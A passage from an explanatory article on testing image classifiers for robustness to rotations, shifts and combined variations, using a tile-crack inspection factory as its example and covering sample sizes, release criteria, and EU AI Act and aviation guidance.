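The factory should also record how often each value occurs, because neighbour accuracy is an average over variants. If most tiles lie within half a degree of straight, a test that gives every angle up to 2° equal weight will probably make the classifier look worse than it is. The factory should test the exact copy of the model it will use, with the same resizing and cropping software, because two versions of ResNet-50 differed greatly in how often one-pixel shifts changed their labels.

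### What people can still recognise

A classifier shouldn't fail a test because of pictures that a person couldn't recognise either. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured how much a picture can be altered before people stop recognising what it shows. They showed about 2,000 people original and altered photographs for 0.2 seconds each, and asked whether each one contained a car. The eight alterations included frost, blur and changes in brightness.

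For each alteration, Hu and colleagues sorted the photographs by how much they had visibly changed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

visible change = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is a standard measure of how much of the original picture's visual information survives an alteration. Researchers used it to measure visible change, which they set to 0 if people couldn't notice the alteration or if it improved the picture. They then found the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals, and they argue that a classifier's accuracy shouldn't drop before that point either. In the same way, they found a second limit, where people began to give different answers to the original and the altered picture.

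The first limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, so a company can't simply reuse a limit from another collection of images. The limit also depends on how many people take part in the experiment, because a small test can miss a real drop in accuracy and set the range too wide.

None of the eight alterations was spatial, and the scale suits changes such as noise and blur, not rotation. To cover spatial variation, someone would have to repeat the experiment using angles, distances or the share of the object left in the frame. That wouldn't take long, since the 5,000 answers Hu and colleagues collected on altered pictures for each alteration add up to only 17 minutes of viewing time.

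The factory should test the movements it expects, as long as people can still recognise the object in the resulting views. People can probably spot a cracked tile at any angle, so the factory only needs to test rotations up to the expected 2°. A shift, however, can move a crack out of the frame, where no classifier can find it. If that happens in normal use, the factory needs a wider view or a second camera.

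### Combinations of variations

Testing each variation separately can miss failures. Suppose a photograph has a margin of 2.0, and that a slight tilt, a small shift and a change of size each lower it by 0.8. If the effects add up, the results are:

| Variations applied | Margin left | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | Correct |
| Any one | 1.2 | Correct |
| Any two | 0.4 | Correct |
| All three | −0.4 | Wrong |

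The classifier passes every test of one or two variations and fails only when all three occur together.

Testing every combination of variations soon requires many tests. Three variations at six levels each, including "none", give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. One leaves the picture unaltered, 15 use a single variation, 75 use two and 125 use all three. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a tool that tests only the 91 combinations with at most two variations and predicts the results for the other 125.

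The tool uses results for pairs of variations as well as single ones, because variations can interact. If they acted independently, multiplying their separate accuracies would be enough. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate variations would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. In the example above, however, multiplying gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, when the true accuracy is 0. The tool trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict accuracy from the level of each variation.

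Arif and colleagues tried this on four vision tasks and one language task. The vision tasks included handwritten digits with changes of zoom and road scenes with changes of position and scale. The tool reduced the number of model runs by 58% to 83%, and most of its predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. But the predicted average for combinations with all three variations at level 3 or above was off by up to 11 points, which could easily decide whether a model passes. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can be wrong when a failure appears only with three or more variations, and suggest running some of those combinations as well.

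TestifAI predicts average accuracy over a whole dataset, so it can't identify fragile images. A simpler way to find them is to give every variant of an image a random tilt, shift and size at the same time. The 740 variants calculated earlier are still enough to measure neighbour accuracy to within 0.05, however many properties vary. TestifAI is more useful for finding which combination of changes causes the errors.

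Combining variations can also make a picture unrecognisable when each is harmless on its own. Arif and colleagues tried to detect this with an automatic score for realism, but some pictures with equal scores were recognisable and others weren't. A person should therefore look at a sample of the most heavily altered variants.

### The sample of images

The University of York's guidance *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence from test data that is kept separate from the training data and covers every operating scenario the developer has defined. For the factory, this means testing on tiles of every design, from every production line and at all times of day.

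Testing also means collecting rare cases on purpose. If one tile in 1,000 is cracked, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one cracked tile. The factory should collect cracked tiles separately and report the model's results on them separately.

The sample size depends on what the factory wants to show. If none of 299 images is fragile, the factory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such images are fragile. If no more than 12 of 1,000 images are fragile, it can be equally confident that the share is below 2%. These figures assume independent images, so ten photographs of the same tile don't count as ten independent images. Testing 740 variants of each of 1,000 images takes 740,000 runs of the model, fewer than one pass through the ImageNet training set requires.

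### Reporting the worst part

The spread of neighbour accuracy should appear next to the mean. The factory's results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Measure | 1,000 intact tiles | 1,000 cracked tiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on original photographs | 99% | 97% |
| Mean neighbour accuracy | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Mean of the lowest 5% of images | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Images below 0.75 | 8 | 45 |
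| Upper limit on the fragile share (95% confidence) | 1.4% | 5.7% |

In production, where one tile in 1,000 is cracked, the overall mean would be 0.99, and the problem with cracked tiles would be invisible.

The next step is to look for causes that the 45 fragile images share. It helps to plot the angles and positions at which the model fails on each image. If 30 of the 45 tiles have a crack near the edge, and the model fails when a shift moves that edge out of the frame, the factory should widen the camera's view. If most of the fragile tiles have a design that was rare in the training data, more photographs of that design would probably help. Some of the labels may also be wrong. A pattern among only 45 images can arise by chance, so the factory should check it on new photographs before spending much on a repair.

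### Setting a release criterion

The factory should choose its criterion before it sees the results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a model that narrowly fails. It might require 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of cracked tiles are fragile under the expected movements. The model in the table would fail, because as many as 5.7% could be fragile.

Hu and colleagues use a stricter rule that allows no loss of accuracy. They estimated that noise within the range people tolerate lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. For the network to pass with 95% confidence, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors must be zero or less. The sum was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45, so the network failed.

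That rule seems too strict, since a network that loses no accuracy would pass only about 5% of the time. Stating an acceptable loss in advance would be more sensible. ResNet-50 would have passed with a limit of two points. The rule also tests average accuracy, so a model could pass while getting some images wrong that it used to get right, as long as it corrected as many others. The second rule used by Hu and colleagues, on how often labels stay the same, would catch much of this.

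A criterion should also reflect what errors cost. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 tiles a day, of which 10 are cracked, and that its variants match the conditions on the belt. With the mean neighbour accuracies in the table, the model would reject about 100 intact tiles a day and miss 0.4 cracked ones. If an intact tile is worth €1 and selling a cracked one costs €500, the missed cracks cost €200 a day and the rejected tiles €100. Missed cracks should therefore have the tighter limit, even though they are rarer. A fragile image that fails only at angles the belt never produces adds nothing to these costs.

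A model that narrowly fails may still be usable with a run-time alarm that sends doubtful tiles to a person, but then the factory should test the model and the alarm together. If the factory retrains the model instead, it needs a new sample for the final test.

### What the test can't show

The confidence limits above apply only to images that resemble the sample. They don't cover a new tile design or a lamp that has started to fade.

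Moving a camera also differs from rotating a finished picture in software, because it can change the perspective, reflections and focus, and can blur the picture. The skin-lesion results suggest that this difference can be large. To check, the factory could photograph 200 tiles ten times each while moving the camera through its expected range. If the model fails much more often on these photographs than on the software variants, the factory should base its decision on the photographs.

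Random variants can also miss a narrow range of angles at which the model fails, and current methods can rarely prove that no such range exists, as with the runway classifier.

### What European rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate and robust. According to *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), robustness requires a system to work reliably in normal and adverse conditions, resist manipulation and recover safely from failures. The paper's suggested checks include stress tests with unusual cases and monitoring for changes in the data.

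The duty doesn't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Act leaves the technical details to European standards. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18229-2 should cover accuracy and robustness, but European standards usually avoid hard value judgments. Deciding how many fragile images are acceptable is such a judgment, so companies may have to make it themselves even after the standard appears. By October 2026, only one standard for the Act had appeared, and it covered quality management.

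Aviation has more detailed guidance, but its AI rules aren't final either. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had still not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

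For now, developers can use the guidance in EASA's concept paper on machine learning that assists or works with people. Under this guidance, a developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate and shows that the tests cover them without gaps. One suggested way is to divide the range of conditions into small cells and check that each cell has enough data and that the model is stable within it. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue, which extends the guidance to systems that are more automated and may operate without a person present.

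Neither Article 15 nor the aviation guidance appears to require a robustness score for each image. Under Article 15, a company could present overall measures, unless the coming standard requires more. Results for each of EASA's cells would be more detailed and could show that a model fails only at a certain distance and angle. But an average within one cell can still hide a few fragile images among many robust ones.

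Another risk is that companies will measure only stability. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, defines stability as giving the same output when the input changes in specified ways. A classifier that calls a cracked tile intact from every angle would meet that definition, so a company that reports stability to a regulator should also report neighbour accuracy.
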